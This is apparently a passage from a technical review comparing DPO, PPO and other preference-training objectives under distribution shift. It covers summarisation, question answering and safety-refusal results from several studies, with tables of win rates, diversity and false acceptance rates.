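*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) tested DPO, but not PPO, on Microsoft's Phi-3-mini model. GPT-4o preferred the human summary to DPO's on 58.5% of about 1,000 news articles, so DPO won about 41%. The same experiment shows that comparing models through a shared reference can be inaccurate. DRDO, the paper's proposed method, lost to the human summaries 52.8% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, these two results imply that DRDO would beat DPO in about 56% of direct comparisons, but GPT-4o preferred DRDO in about 80%. The news scores for DPO and PPO all come from comparisons with human summaries,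 so a direct comparison could give a wider or narrower lead than the 62% calculated above.

### Five objectives on two base models

Karouzos and colleagues ran the broadest version of the test, comparing DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO, but not IPO. They started from the pre-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, without instruction tuning, to isolate the effect of each later stage. They trained them with LoRA in a single pass over about 92,000 Reddit preference pairs. The news articles average 760 tokens and the Reddit posts 310, so the models had to handle longer texts as well as a different topic and tone.

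The runs below used Reddit data for SFT and then for preference training. The scores are win rates against human summaries, with GPT-5-nano as judge.

| Training | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Llama, gap | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news | OLMo, gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 | 41.8% | 39.1% | 2.6 |
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | 43.1% | 39.0% | 4.1 |
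| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 | 40.7% | 41.7% | −1.0 |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 | 40.9% | 39.6% | 1.2 |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 25.7 | 67.3% | 54.0% | 13.3 |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 | 48.2% | 41.7% | 6.5 |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 51.1% | 42.8% | 8.3 |

### Llama: equal on news, far apart on Reddit

With Llama, the generalisation gaps of DPO and PPO differ by 47 points, almost entirely because of their Reddit scores. Compared with the SFT model all three started from, DPO gained 30 points on Reddit, GRPO gained 3 and PPO lost 15. On news, DPO gained 22 points, GRPO 23 and PPO 24.

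Karouzos and colleagues conclude that offline methods such as DPO over-specialise in the source domain and are brittle under shift because they train on a fixed set of pairs. But the scores don't show that over-specialising hurt DPO on news, where it kept nearly three-quarters of its Reddit gain and matched the two reinforcement-learning methods. A developer serving both Reddit and news users would do better with the DPO model than with the PPO model, which is no better on news and 46 points worse on Reddit.

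KTO also kept about 70% of its Reddit gain on news, but the gain was smaller to begin with. ORPO barely changed the SFT model in either domain.

PPO's result is hard to explain. It trained on Reddit posts, with a reward model built from judgements of Reddit summaries, yet its Reddit score fell to about that of the untrained model while its news score rose by 24 points. Karouzos and colleagues partly blame unstable training, which could explain the loss on Reddit but not the gain on news. The same pattern appeared when they started PPO from a model fine-tuned on news (45.1% on Reddit and 60.1% on news), so it is probably not an accident of one run. It did not appear when the SFT data mixed both domains.

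Length is one possible cause, if PPO made the summaries longer. Comparing the lengths of the models' summaries in the two domains would test this.

When Karouzos and colleagues skipped SFT and applied DPO directly to the base Llama model, DPO's score fell 5 points on Reddit, to 85.2%, and 20 points on news, to 38.3%. KTO's score on news also fell, by 10 points. Without SFT, the reference policy for DPO and KTO is the base model, which won only 16% of comparisons on news. ORPO, which uses no reference policy, did better on news without a separate SFT stage (47.6%) than with one (35.3%).

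### Why OLMo hardly moved

After DPO, OLMo won about 41% of comparisons on Reddit and 42% on news, close to its scores before any fine-tuning. The gap of −1.0 between the two is therefore not evidence of robustness. KTO had equally little effect. ORPO, which did not improve Llama, raised OLMo's win rate over SFT by 24 points on Reddit and 15 on news.

Undertraining might explain the flat results. One pass over 92,000 pairs in batches of 128 gives only about 720 updates, and the optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. In the first version of the study, from January 2026, Karouzos and colleagues report a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for DPO, KTO and ORPO. In the latest version, they report $10^{-5}$ for DPO and ORPO and $8 \times 10^{-7}$ for KTO. They also change PPO's KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 and its clipping range from 0.2 to 0.1.

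Despite these changes, the win rates for models trained only on Reddit are the same in both versions, to two decimal places. Runs with different settings would almost certainly have produced different scores, so at least one version probably describes the settings wrongly. If DPO ran at the lower learning rate, its updates could have moved the weights only about a tenth as far, which makes undertraining more plausible.

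Other results suggest that undertraining isn't the whole explanation. The same objectives moved Llama by 20 to 30 points on Reddit, and they also moved OLMo when the SFT data included news articles. DPO on the same Reddit pairs then scored 87.8% on Reddit instead of 40.7%, and KTO scored 77.4% instead of 40.9%. The starting SFT models had nearly the same Reddit scores, between 41% and 43%, and adding news articles is unlikely to double a model's score on Reddit. The flat runs may have failed for a technical reason, such as an error in loading the model, though the published scores can't confirm this. The code is public, but until someone reruns them, OLMo's results are weak evidence about how robust DPO is.

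The four comparisons of DPO and PPO give no consistent winner on news:

| Study and base model | DPO, Reddit | PPO, Reddit | DPO, news | PPO, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-J | 61% | 57% | 36% | 26% |
| *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Pythia 2.8B | 52.6% | 62.3% | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 89.9% | 44.3% | 58.1% | 59.7% |
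| Karouzos and colleagues, OLMo 3 7B | 40.7% | 48.2% | 41.7% | 41.7% |

The only large lead on news is DPO's, in the oldest study. DPO's news score ranges from 6% to 58% across the four rows, a spread several times larger than any difference between the two objectives. The judges and references also differ, so not all of this spread comes from the models.

### Variety in the news summaries

Karouzos and colleagues also computed their three diversity scores for Llama's news summaries. The models trained only on Reddit scored:

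| Training | Syntactic diversity | Semantic diversity | Logical diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 0.86 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| DPO | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| KTO | 0.76 | 0.41 | 1.07 |
| ORPO | 0.76 | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| PPO | 0.63 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| GRPO | 0.68 | 0.35 | 1.08 |

Preference training reduced variety in wording and meaning under every objective. PPO had the lowest syntactic and semantic diversity scores. Karouzos and colleagues say that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity, but in these runs that is true at most for GRPO, and only for variety in meaning. GRPO matched DPO's win rate on news with more variety in meaning (0.35 against 0.24), so it may be the better choice where users want several different drafts.

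DPO had the lowest logical diversity, which is an advantage for news. Its low logical diversity probably results in part from its low semantic diversity, since summaries with similar content have fewer chances to contradict one another.

The DPO model also kept the tone of each article. Its summary of a column about food trends begins, "Some of the latest food fads are worth a try, others are bonkers". Karouzos and colleagues say this preserves a distinct editorial voice, but it could equally be a habit learned from Reddit, where people summarise their own posts in their own voice. A newspaper might not want a summary that adopts the columnist's opinion, but the judge was asked only about important points, precision and conciseness.

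### From engineering questions to cooking questions

In the move from r/AskEngineers to r/AskCulinary, the format stays the same while the topic and the expected kind of expertise change. The win rates for models trained only on engineering questions were:

| Training | Llama, engineering | Llama, cooking | OLMo, engineering | OLMo, cooking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.6% | 61.4% | 60.7% | 57.3% |
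| SFT only | 60.7% | 60.1% | 61.3% | 64.4% |
| DPO | 60.7% | 61.5% | 60.3% | 57.5% |
| KTO | 61.0% | 59.0% | 62.7% | 58.6% |
| ORPO | 54.1% | 58.3% | 53.3% | 48.1% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 58.1% | 61.0% | 58.2% |
| GRPO | 54.9% | 62.0% | 61.5% | 58.3% |

Win rates differ little between the question forums, with the largest gap about 7 points in favour of cooking. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that general signs of a helpful answer transfer more easily than the conventions of news writing. In the first version of the paper, they described the question-answering win rates as staying within a 3-point band, but the latest version widens this to 8 points either way, which fits the figures better.

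The small gaps may also mean that the models learned little from the engineering pairs. Llama's engineering score was the same after DPO as after SFT, and no objective beat the untrained Llama on cooking by more than 0.6 points. If preference training adds almost nothing in the source domain, little can be lost when the domain changes, so this test is a poor way to tell robust objectives from fragile ones.

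OLMo's scores suggest that preference training hurt its performance on cooking questions, though this isn't visible in the gaps between its engineering and cooking scores. SFT on engineering questions raised its cooking score from 57.3% to 64.4%. Each of the five preference objectives then lowered it by 6 to 16 points, while the engineering score hardly changed except under ORPO. The gaps after DPO, PPO and GRPO are all about 3 points, the same as before SFT. But each figure comes from one training run, and the SFT model's high cooking score could be partly luck.

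### The turkey question

One cooking question shows what the judge may have missed. A user asks whether recipes put chopped celery, carrots and onions under a roasting turkey for flavour or to stop the dripping fat from smoking. The user has only string beans and asks whether those would do.

The untrained Llama answers that the vegetables flavour the gravy. The DPO model trained on engineering questions acknowledges that flavour matters but explains the practice mainly as a way to control heat and fat. It says the vegetables keep the bird from sticking, protect its underside from burning and soak up fat that might otherwise smoke or start a fire. It never mentions gravy or the string beans. Karouzos and colleagues call this an engineering persona and note that the judge accepts such answers as helpful because they give logical reasons. The human reference is a weak comparison here because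 it recommends putting potatoes under the bird and doesn't address either question.

With new instructions telling the judge to expect a cook's style, the DPO model's score on cooking questions fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, and the score of the SFT model trained on engineering questions fell from 60.1% to 57.1%. The two drops are similar, so DPO added little to the mismatch. But a model fine-tuned on the cooking forum itself also lost 3.5 points, which engineering habits can't explain. The revised judge may also penalize the casual style of forum answers, in which case part of the engineering models' drop is unrelated to domain shift.

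### Between kinds of harmful request

The latest version of the study adds the third test, which moves from cybercrime requests to violent ones and uses OpenAI's moderation tool to score safety. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored 35.9% on cybercrime and 48.2% on violence. When Karouzos and colleagues applied preference training directly to this model, without SFT, KTO reached 74.5% on cybercrime and 76.5% on violence, and DPO reached 55.2% and 58.1%. Both methods scored slightly higher on violence than on cybercrime, and KTO led DPO by about 19 points on cybercrime and 18 on violence. After SFT on cybercrime data followed by PPO, OLMo's cybercrime score was 12.28 points below its violence score, the same gap as before fine-tuning, so PPO may have changed the model very little.

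## Experiments on instruction following and safety

A chat model has to follow many kinds of instructions and refuse unsafe ones. Kirk and colleagues set the pattern for testing instruction following under distribution shift. They compared PPO with SFT, the stage before it, but did not test DPO. Their study therefore shows what reinforcement learning adds to SFT, but not whether an offline objective such as DPO would add as much.

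### SFT, best-of-16 and PPO

For summarisation, Kirk et al. fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts, trained a reward model on about 64,000 comparisons and ran PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05. They also tested best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. Best-of-16 uses the reward model but leaves the policy unchanged, so comparing it with PPO separates the effect of the reward model from that of reinforcement learning.

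With GPT-4 as judge, best-of-16 beat PPO and PPO beat SFT on both Reddit posts and news articles. All three scored lower on news, by similar amounts. The reward model ranked 75.8% of the Reddit pairs correctly and 71.6% of the news pairs. Human labellers also agree with each other less on news (about 66%, against 70% on Reddit), so the reward model's lower accuracy there may come entirely from less consistent labels. Kirk and colleagues attribute the whole drop in best-of-16 to the SFT model, which wrote the candidates.

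PPO's lead over SFT on news depends heavily on the judge. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred PPO's summary to the human reference 24% of the time and SFT's 8% of the time, while human labellers preferred both models' summaries to the reference at the same rate, 30%. The check is too small to be conclusive, since GPT-4's percentages represent only six wins for PPO and two for SFT.

The instruction-following experiments used existing LLaMA 7B models from AlpacaFarm. PPO beat best-of-16, and best-of-16 beat SFT, on all three test sets. The gap between familiar prompts and AlpacaEval was similar for all three methods, but PPO lost much less than the others on Sequential Instructions. Those prompts contain several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. In direct comparisons with SFT, PPO and best-of-16 also scored about 3.5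 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar prompts.

Kirk and colleagues suggest that PPO's advantage over SFT grows with the size of the shift, which would explain why RLHF models do well with real users. Their evidence is one test set, Sequential Instructions, which differs from the training prompts mainly in difficulty. Answer length may also contribute to the advantage, since the PPO models tend to write longer answers than the others and a three-part request gives a long answer more chances to earn credit from GPT-4.

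They also trained OPT models of 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters on parts of the Reddit data and tested them on the rest. One split separated short posts from long ones, another divided posts by sentiment, and a third used only r/relationships for training. For SFT, only the split by length produced a noticeable generalisation gap. PPO's gap shrank as the models grew. Best-of-64 overtook PPO in models above 2.7 billion parameters, but a separate reward model scored the outputs, which may favour a method that picks answers by reward.

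Why PPO might generalise better than SFT is an open question. Kirk et al. cite work on imitation learning in which methods that also train on situations outside the demonstrations often generalise better than methods that only copy the demonstrations. PPO similarly learns from answers that no human wrote. Kirk et al. did not test this explanation. If it is right, DPO should be at a disadvantage because it trains on a fixed set of answers.

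### Less variety after PPO

PPO's summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT's. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT models, syntactic diversity fell from 0.79 with SFT to 0.07 with PPO, and semantic diversity fell from 0.45 to 0.06, so 16 PPO summaries of one post would be nearly identical. Diversity across posts fell far less. Best-of-16 was about as diverse as SFT across posts, or more so, which suggests that the optimisation contributed to the loss and the reward model alone did not cause it.

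When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 1.0, summaries of the same post became less varied and generally worse. The exact optimum of the RLHF objective approaches the SFT model as the coefficient grows, so a stronger penalty should have restored variety. This result implies that their PPO runs ended some way from the optimum, and theoretical results about the optimum may therefore be a poor guide to such runs.

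The instruction-following models showed no meaningful differences in diversity. Kirk's team suspect that the scores work poorly on long answers.

### Adding the offline objectives

Janiak and colleagues kept much of this design and added DPO, KTO and ORPO. They started every method from AlpacaFarm's LLaMA-7B model, which was fine-tuned on general instructions. The preference data combined AlpacaFarm comparisons with pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in which one answer is safe and the other unsafe. PPO and best-of-16 used the same reward model, trained on the combined data.

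The safety tests use 2,465 harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF (treated as in-distribution), 700 from BeaverTails and 1,000 from DataAdvisor. The table gives false acceptance rates at temperature 0.1, meaning the share of these requests that received a harmful answer.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF (ID) | BeaverTails (OOD) | DataAdvisor (OOD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
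| Best-of-16 | 13.3% | 54.0% | 88.1% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

On held-out PKU-SafeRLHF requests, the four preference objectives are within 6 points of each other, and KTO looks slightly safer than PPO. On DataAdvisor, KTO gives harmful answers to over a third of requests and PPO to 0.4%. A developer who tested only on the PKU-SafeRLHF requests would not have seen this gap.

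DPO, KTO and ORPO all train on fixed data, but DPO scores close to PPO, an online method, while KTO and ORPO are far behind. The split therefore isn't between online and offline methods. DPO scores 5 points higher than PPO on BeaverTails and 2 points lower on DataAdvisor. Both differences are larger than prompt sampling would normally produce with this many prompts, but each model comes from a single training run, so they could still reflect variation between runs.

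It is hard to say how unfamiliar the two OOD safety sets are. Janiak and colleagues give embedding similarities for the ordinary instruction sets but not for the harmful ones, and they acknowledge that safety datasets cover too many subjects to split cleanly. Which set is harder depends on the model. The SFT, KTO and ORPO models did worse on DataAdvisor than on BeaverTails, whereas the DPO and PPO models did better. One possible reason is that DataAdvisor's requests are openly harmful, so a model that tends to refuse in general will refuse nearly all of them.

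### Why picking the best answer helped so little

Kirk's team had expected best-of-N sampling to do well on safety, because recognising toxic text is probably easier than never writing it, though they warned that the underlying model would limit the result. The limit was severe in the later study, because the SFT model's 16 answers to a request barely differed at temperature 0.1, which left best-of-N little variety to select from.

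At temperature 1.0, best-of-16 still gave harmful answers to 73.9% of DataAdvisor's requests, compared with 91.3% for the SFT model. If each SFT answer independently had an 8.7% chance of being harmless, all 16 would be harmful for only 23% of requests, and a perfect reward model would achieve that rate. Either the SFT model gave no safe answer to most requests, or the reward model often chose a harmful answer when a safe one was available.

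PPO, trained with the same reward model, reached 2.0% at temperature 1.0. PPO can make a rare refusal slightly more common on one training prompt and then sample more refusals in the next round, and refusals can spread to requests that the SFT model would never have refused. Best-of-16 only selects among the SFT model's samples, so its poor result mainly reflects the SFT model and is weak evidence about the quality of the reward model.

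### Factuality and conciseness

On ordinary instructions the objectives rank differently. These are win-tie rates at temperature 0.1, with the gap in points from AlpacaFarm, the familiar set:

| Training | Factuality, AlpacaEval | Gap | Factuality, Sequential Instructions | Gap | Conciseness, AlpacaEval | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 62.0% | 14.1 | 75.8% | 0.3 | 53.4% | 12.9 |
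| Best-of-16 | 64.0% | 14.7 | 79.5% | −0.8 | 46.3% | 13.8 |
| DPO | 63.4% | 14.6 | 82.7% | −4.8 | 31.7% | 17.3 |
| PPO | 58.9% | 17.3 | 74.5% | 1.7 | 58.4% | 5.8 |
| KTO | 65.8% | 12.5 | 83.9% | −5.6 | 37.8% | 5.2 |
| ORPO | 64.2% | 16.0 | 77.1% | 3.1 | 53.0% | 11.9 |

PPO is the least factual model on both unfamiliar sets and the most concise on AlpacaEval. KTO is the most factual on both unfamiliar sets. It has the smallest gap in conciseness between familiar and unfamiliar prompts, but only because its answers to familiar prompts are already wordy. DPO is the safest model on two of the three harmful sets but the least concise.

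Most differences in factuality on AlpacaEval are small. With 805 prompts, prompt sampling alone can produce a difference of nearly 5 points between two models, so KTO's lead over PPO is probably real, but its leads over ORPO and DPO may not be. PPO's score is also in doubt, because another table in the study implies 65.7%, level with KTO. A score of 58.9% is more likely, since the study's tables agree on it at temperature 1.0.

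On Sequential Instructions, where Kirk's team found PPO well ahead, Janiak and colleagues found that PPO scored a point below SFT on factuality, while DPO and KTO scored 7 to 8 points above SFT. This casts doubt on the idea that PPO copes best with hard shifts, but the two results can both be right. Kirk's judge chose the better answer overall, while Janiak's judged correctness and completeness separately, and Janiak and colleagues suspect that overall win rates partly reward style. They also report that AlpacaFarm's own PPO model, which Kirk's team tested, tended strongly towards long answers, and that their PPO model, which was also trained on safety pairs, did not. Length could therefore explain part of the PPO lead that Kirk's team found.

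On conciseness in Reddit summaries, SFT and the four preference objectives all score between 53.7% and 54.4%. Janiak's team say DPO and KTO performed exceptionally well here despite low scores on familiar prompts, but they improved only relative to those low scores and ended up level with the other methods.

DPO scored highest for proactivity, which includes offering an alternative when refusing, on every set of harmful prompts. On DataAdvisor it scored 55.7% to PPO's 22.1%, although PPO refused slightly more often. DPO's longer refusals are probably better for a user in distress who asks for something dangerous, while PPO's brevity is probably better for someone asking how long it takes to paint a room.

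PPO also lost less diversity than Kirk's results on summaries suggest. At temperature 1.0, its semantic diversity was higher than SFT's on AlpacaEval (0.302 against 0.288) and lower on Reddit summaries (0.340 against 0.370). KTO lost the most diversity on AlpacaEval, where it scored 0.195. The two PPO models differ in both their training task and their KL coefficient (0.4 here, 0.05 in the earlier study), so the difference in results can't be attributed to a single cause.

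### The check on a second model

Janiak and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2, a newer model, without PPO, and report results at temperature 1.0. At that temperature, DPO had lower false acceptance rates than KTO on LLaMA-7B but higher rates on Qwen2. On LLaMA-7B, DPO's rates were 1.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, 11.0% on BeaverTails and 2.4% on DataAdvisor, compared with 4.0%, 28.6% and 34.3% for KTO. On Qwen2, DPO's rates on the same datasets were 7.3%, 42.4% and 42.1%, compared with 1.7%, 16.9% and 15.8% for KTO.

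DPO's safety under shift differed greatly between the two models, although the team describe the trade-offs as consistent across them. On DataAdvisor, DPO let through one harmful request in forty with LLaMA-7B and two in five with Qwen2. KTO also did much better than DPO in Karouzos and colleagues' safety test on OLMo 3 7B, so DPO's strong result on LLaMA-7B may be the exception.

The Qwen2 results also lack a reliable baseline. The SFT row gives a false acceptance rate of 0.4% on BeaverTails, but the study's table of gaps implies about 60%, so the numbers are probably in the wrong cells. Because the team did not train Qwen2 with PPO, their comparison of PPO with DPO on safety rests entirely on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model.

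### What else could explain the safety ranking

The SFT data contained no safety examples, so the model had hardly learned to refuse before preference training began. The experiment therefore tests how well each objective teaches refusal almost from scratch. Janiak's team chose this set-up to isolate the effect of the safety pairs, but they acknowledge that it is unusual. They attribute ORPO's weak result to the SFT term in its loss, which is doubtful. SFT alone did badly because its data lacked refusals, whereas ORPO's SFT term trained on the safe answers.

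*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) trained a model to refuse in Hausa. After SFT on the paper's best-quality data, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. DPO cut that to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. The test involved no change of domain, but it shows that DPO can reduce excessive refusal after SFT has taught a model to refuse, which Janiak's set-up could not show.

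Training settings may also affect the ranking. DPO ran with β = 0.1 and KTO with β = 0.5, and a larger β in either loss keeps the trained policy closer to the reference policy. The reference policy complied with most harmful requests, so the larger β may have kept KTO closer to unsafe behavior. For PPO, Janiak's team tuned the KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6, because false refusals rose steeply above that. They describe no similar adjustment for DPO.

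PPO's result also depends on its reward model, and a poor one can cancel any advantage. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, reports that PPO with the team's own Polish reward model did no better than DPO. The team settled on DPO-Positive, a variant that penalises any fall in the chosen answer's probability.

The reference answers on the two OOD safety sets are partly synthetic. This probably has little effect on the false acceptance rate, since a judge can recognise a harmful answer without a good reference. It affects proactivity more, because DataAdvisor's references are detailed and supportive, and a short refusal that would pass against a plain reference is judged worse than they are.

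### Refusing too much

A model can lower its false acceptance rate by refusing anything that looks risky. In Janiak's study, false rejection rates at temperature 0.1 were at most 4% for every method and test set, but the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that gave a model no reason to refuse. A harmless question that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, would be a harder test.

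*CompassDPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, uses a harder test of this kind, the OR-Hard-1K prompts. Every aligned model it compared refused a high share of these harmless requests. Its variant had a low rate of harmful answers but refused more harmless prompts than plain DPO did. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), whose baselines include DPO, GRPO and SFT followed by GRPO, also measures refusals of safe prompts separately from harmful answers. Without such a test on the LLaMA-7B models, PPO's 0.4% on DataAdvisor could mean that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it refuses many requests of both kinds.

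### DPO on held-out kinds of attack

*Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) removes one kind of request from the training data and tests on it, which gives a cleaner shift than moving between datasets. The paper trains a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO, using refusals written by Gemini as the chosen answers and the model's own replies to successful attacks as the rejected ones. With every prompt about Native Americans held out, the model withstood 73% of attacks on that group, up from 32%. With one attack strategy held out, in which the attacker argues that the request is logically justified, it withstood 39% of attacks using that strategy, up from 6%.

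DPO removed about 60% of the failures on the unseen group and 35% on the unseen strategy. Most attacks of the new type still succeeded, so refusals learned against known attacks may not protect against new ones. The experiment did not include PPO and was too small to show whether a larger model would generalise better.

DPO can also fail to teach refusal at all. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts with a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model. The first used harmful text from an existing corpus and over-optimised. The second used the model's own harmful answers as the rejected responses, with β = 0.1. In training, the model ranked almost every pair correctly, with a reward margin of 1.0, but it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

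If that margin includes the factor β, as the implicit reward does, then $h$ is 10, and training multiplied the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer by about 22,000. But the harmful answer can start out far more than 22,000 times as likely as a whole refusal, so the model can reach a low loss and still comply. The shift that mattered here was between scoring fixed pairs and writing answers, and accuracy on the training pairs did not reveal it.

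### Other comparisons of offline and online training

Direct comparisons of DPO and reinforcement learning on unfamiliar instructions are scarce. Zeng and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as judge. PPO won 42% of comparisons, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties. The models were trained on the same dataset, so the experiment shows that PPO led on familiar data but doesn't test either method under distribution shift.

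*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) tests on unfamiliar data, using AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, precise formatting instructions and school mathematics problems. Its method, RPO, did best on instruction-heavy tests, and KTO was a strong competitor, particularly for mid-sized models. KTO's result is consistent with Janiak's study, where it had high factuality on AlpacaEval.

The most carefully matched comparison, *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025), trained image generators with DPO and GRPO on the same data and with the same reward models, and let DPO choose from as many images per prompt as GRPO had in each group. DPO did better on familiar prompts and GRPO on unfamiliar ones. Because the reward was the same, the difference must come from how each method uses it or from their training settings. Nobody has shown that this result carries over to text.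 In the LLaMA-7B experiments, DPO did better on one unfamiliar safety set and PPO on the other.

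## Supervised fine-tuning on the target domain

A developer who wants a Reddit-trained summariser to work on news can often find news articles with human summaries, even if nobody has compared two summaries of the same article. The developer can add these articles and their summaries to the SFT data and keep the preference pairs from Reddit. Preference training then starts from a model that has also been fine-tuned on news.

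### Two jobs for the starting model

PPO, DPO, IPO and KTO start training from the SFT model's weights and use a frozen copy of that model as the reference policy in the objective. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the choice of reference policy as often critical for DPO, because with a good SFT model, preference training only has to refine skills the model already has.

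The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then normalises, so fine-tuning the reference policy on the target domain can improve the result even if the reward stays the same. Suppose the reference policy writes a good summary of a news article 10% of the time and, after training on Reddit, the reward is 0.2 higher for good news summaries than for poor ones. With β = 0.1, the odds of a good summary rise by a factor of 7.4, and the share of good summaries reaches 45%. If fine-tuning on news has already raised the starting share to 40%, the same factor raises it to 83%.

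DPO also needs a reference policy that writes answers like the labelled ones. Its loss covers only the labelled answers, so if the model would almost never write anything similar, training changes the answers it does write only as a side effect. Fine-tuning on news improves the model's starting point on news but may move it away from the Reddit summaries in the preference pairs, making it a worse reference policy for learning from those labels.

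### Swapping the reference policy

Xu and colleagues ran an early controlled test of the reference policy's effect. They trained models with DPO and PPO twice on the same task, changing only the starting model, which was also the reference policy.

The safety experiments used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 expert comparisons. One starting model was Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the other was the same model after further SFT on the safe answers in SafeRLHF. Separate evaluation models, not used in training, scored safety and helpfulness.

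The code experiments used APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases, and compared the pre-trained Code Llama 13B with a fine-tuned version. PPO received a reward when a program passed all the tests. For DPO, the model wrote five programs per problem, and those that passed became chosen answers while the rest were rejected. If none passed, a correct solution from the dataset served as the chosen answer. The APPS scores below are the share of problems solved within five attempts.

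| Measure | Reference policy | DPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APPS problems solved | pre-trained model | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| APPS problems solved | SFT model | 12.8% | 15.1% |
| Safe answers | SFT on general instructions | 55.4% | 99.5% |
| Safe answers | further SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | 99.6% |
| Helpfulness score | SFT on general instructions | −4.19 | 1.69 |
| Helpfulness score | further SFT on safe answers | −1.62 | 4.47 |

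Xu and colleagues conclude that distribution shift affects DPO more than PPO. The results on code and safety support this conclusion, although PPO's safety rate was already near its maximum. On helpfulness, the closer reference policy improved both methods about equally, by 2.6 points for DPO and 2.8 for PPO.

On APPS, the pre-trained model solved about 8.5% of problems when shown a few examples, but only 0.24% after DPO, which destroyed nearly all its ability to write working programs. Using the SFT model as the reference policy prevented this, and DPO scored 12.8%. But the SFT model already scored about 12.7% before any preference training, so DPO added almost nothing to it, while PPO added over 2 points. The 12.7% is an average of the SFT model's published scores, weighted by the number of test problems at each difficulty level. The same weighting reproduces PPO's 15.1%.

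Part of the safety gain also comes from the SFT model. The general SFT model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. The study's main safety results include an SFT model at 52.1%, probably the one fine-tuned on safe answers. If so, about 10 of the 16 points that DPO gained from the swap were already there before preference training.

The choice of pairs mattered at least as much. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8% to 80.8%. Also removing pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%, but reduced helpfulness somewhat. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write new answers, labelled them with a reward model and repeated the process, using each round's model as the next reference policy. The safety rate reached 99.9% by the third round, but helpfulness stayed near −3, well below PPO's.

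Running SFT before DPO does not always prevent DPO from making the model worse. On CodeContests, a harder programming test, Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of problems after SFT. DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset reduced this to 0%, and the model produced many meaningless snippets. PPO reached 22.4%.

In all these tests, the training and test prompts come from the same dataset. The shift is between the reference policy's outputs and the labelled answers, so the results do not show how SFT on a new domain affects a model trained on another domain's preferences. Xu and colleagues did not test IPO. IPO's target margin is relative to the reference policy, so a poor reference policy could harm it too, but nobody has measured by how much.

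### Adding news to the fine-tuning data

Karouzos and colleagues tested SFT on the target domain directly. They fine-tuned their two base models on Reddit summaries, on news summaries or on a mixture, and then applied each preference objective to the same Reddit pairs. These are the win rates on news:

| Preference training on Reddit | Llama, Reddit SFT | Llama, news SFT | Llama, mixed SFT | OLMo, Reddit SFT | OLMo, news SFT | OLMo, mixed SFT |
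| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.1% | 54.9% | 57.3% | 39.0% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| DPO | 58.1% | 56.8% | 68.5% | 41.7% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| KTO | 51.1% | 56.4% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 58.7% | 62.1% |
| ORPO | 35.3% | 57.1% | 57.0% | 54.0% | 43.7% | 56.6% |
| PPO | 59.7% | 60.1% | 58.1% | 41.7% | 43.0% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 63.1% | 60.7% | 42.8% | 52.1% | 55.9% |

Mixed SFT was the most dependable choice. It beat Reddit-only SFT in nine of the ten combinations of base model and preference objective and trailed by only 1.6 points in the tenth, PPO on Llama. Mixed SFT followed by DPO gave the best news score for both base models. News-only SFT was less reliable. It beat mixed SFT by at most 2.4 points in some combinations and trailed it by 3 to 13 points in others.

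DPO on Llama scored 38.3% on news with no SFT and 68.5% after SFT on a mix of Reddit and news data. The Reddit-only SFT model scored 36.1% on news before DPO. Adding news to the SFT data raised that score by 21 points, DPO alone raised it by 22, and the two together raised it by 32, so their gains overlap but neither replaces the other. Mixed SFT lowered DPO's Reddit score only slightly, from 89.9% after Reddit-only SFT to 87.7%.

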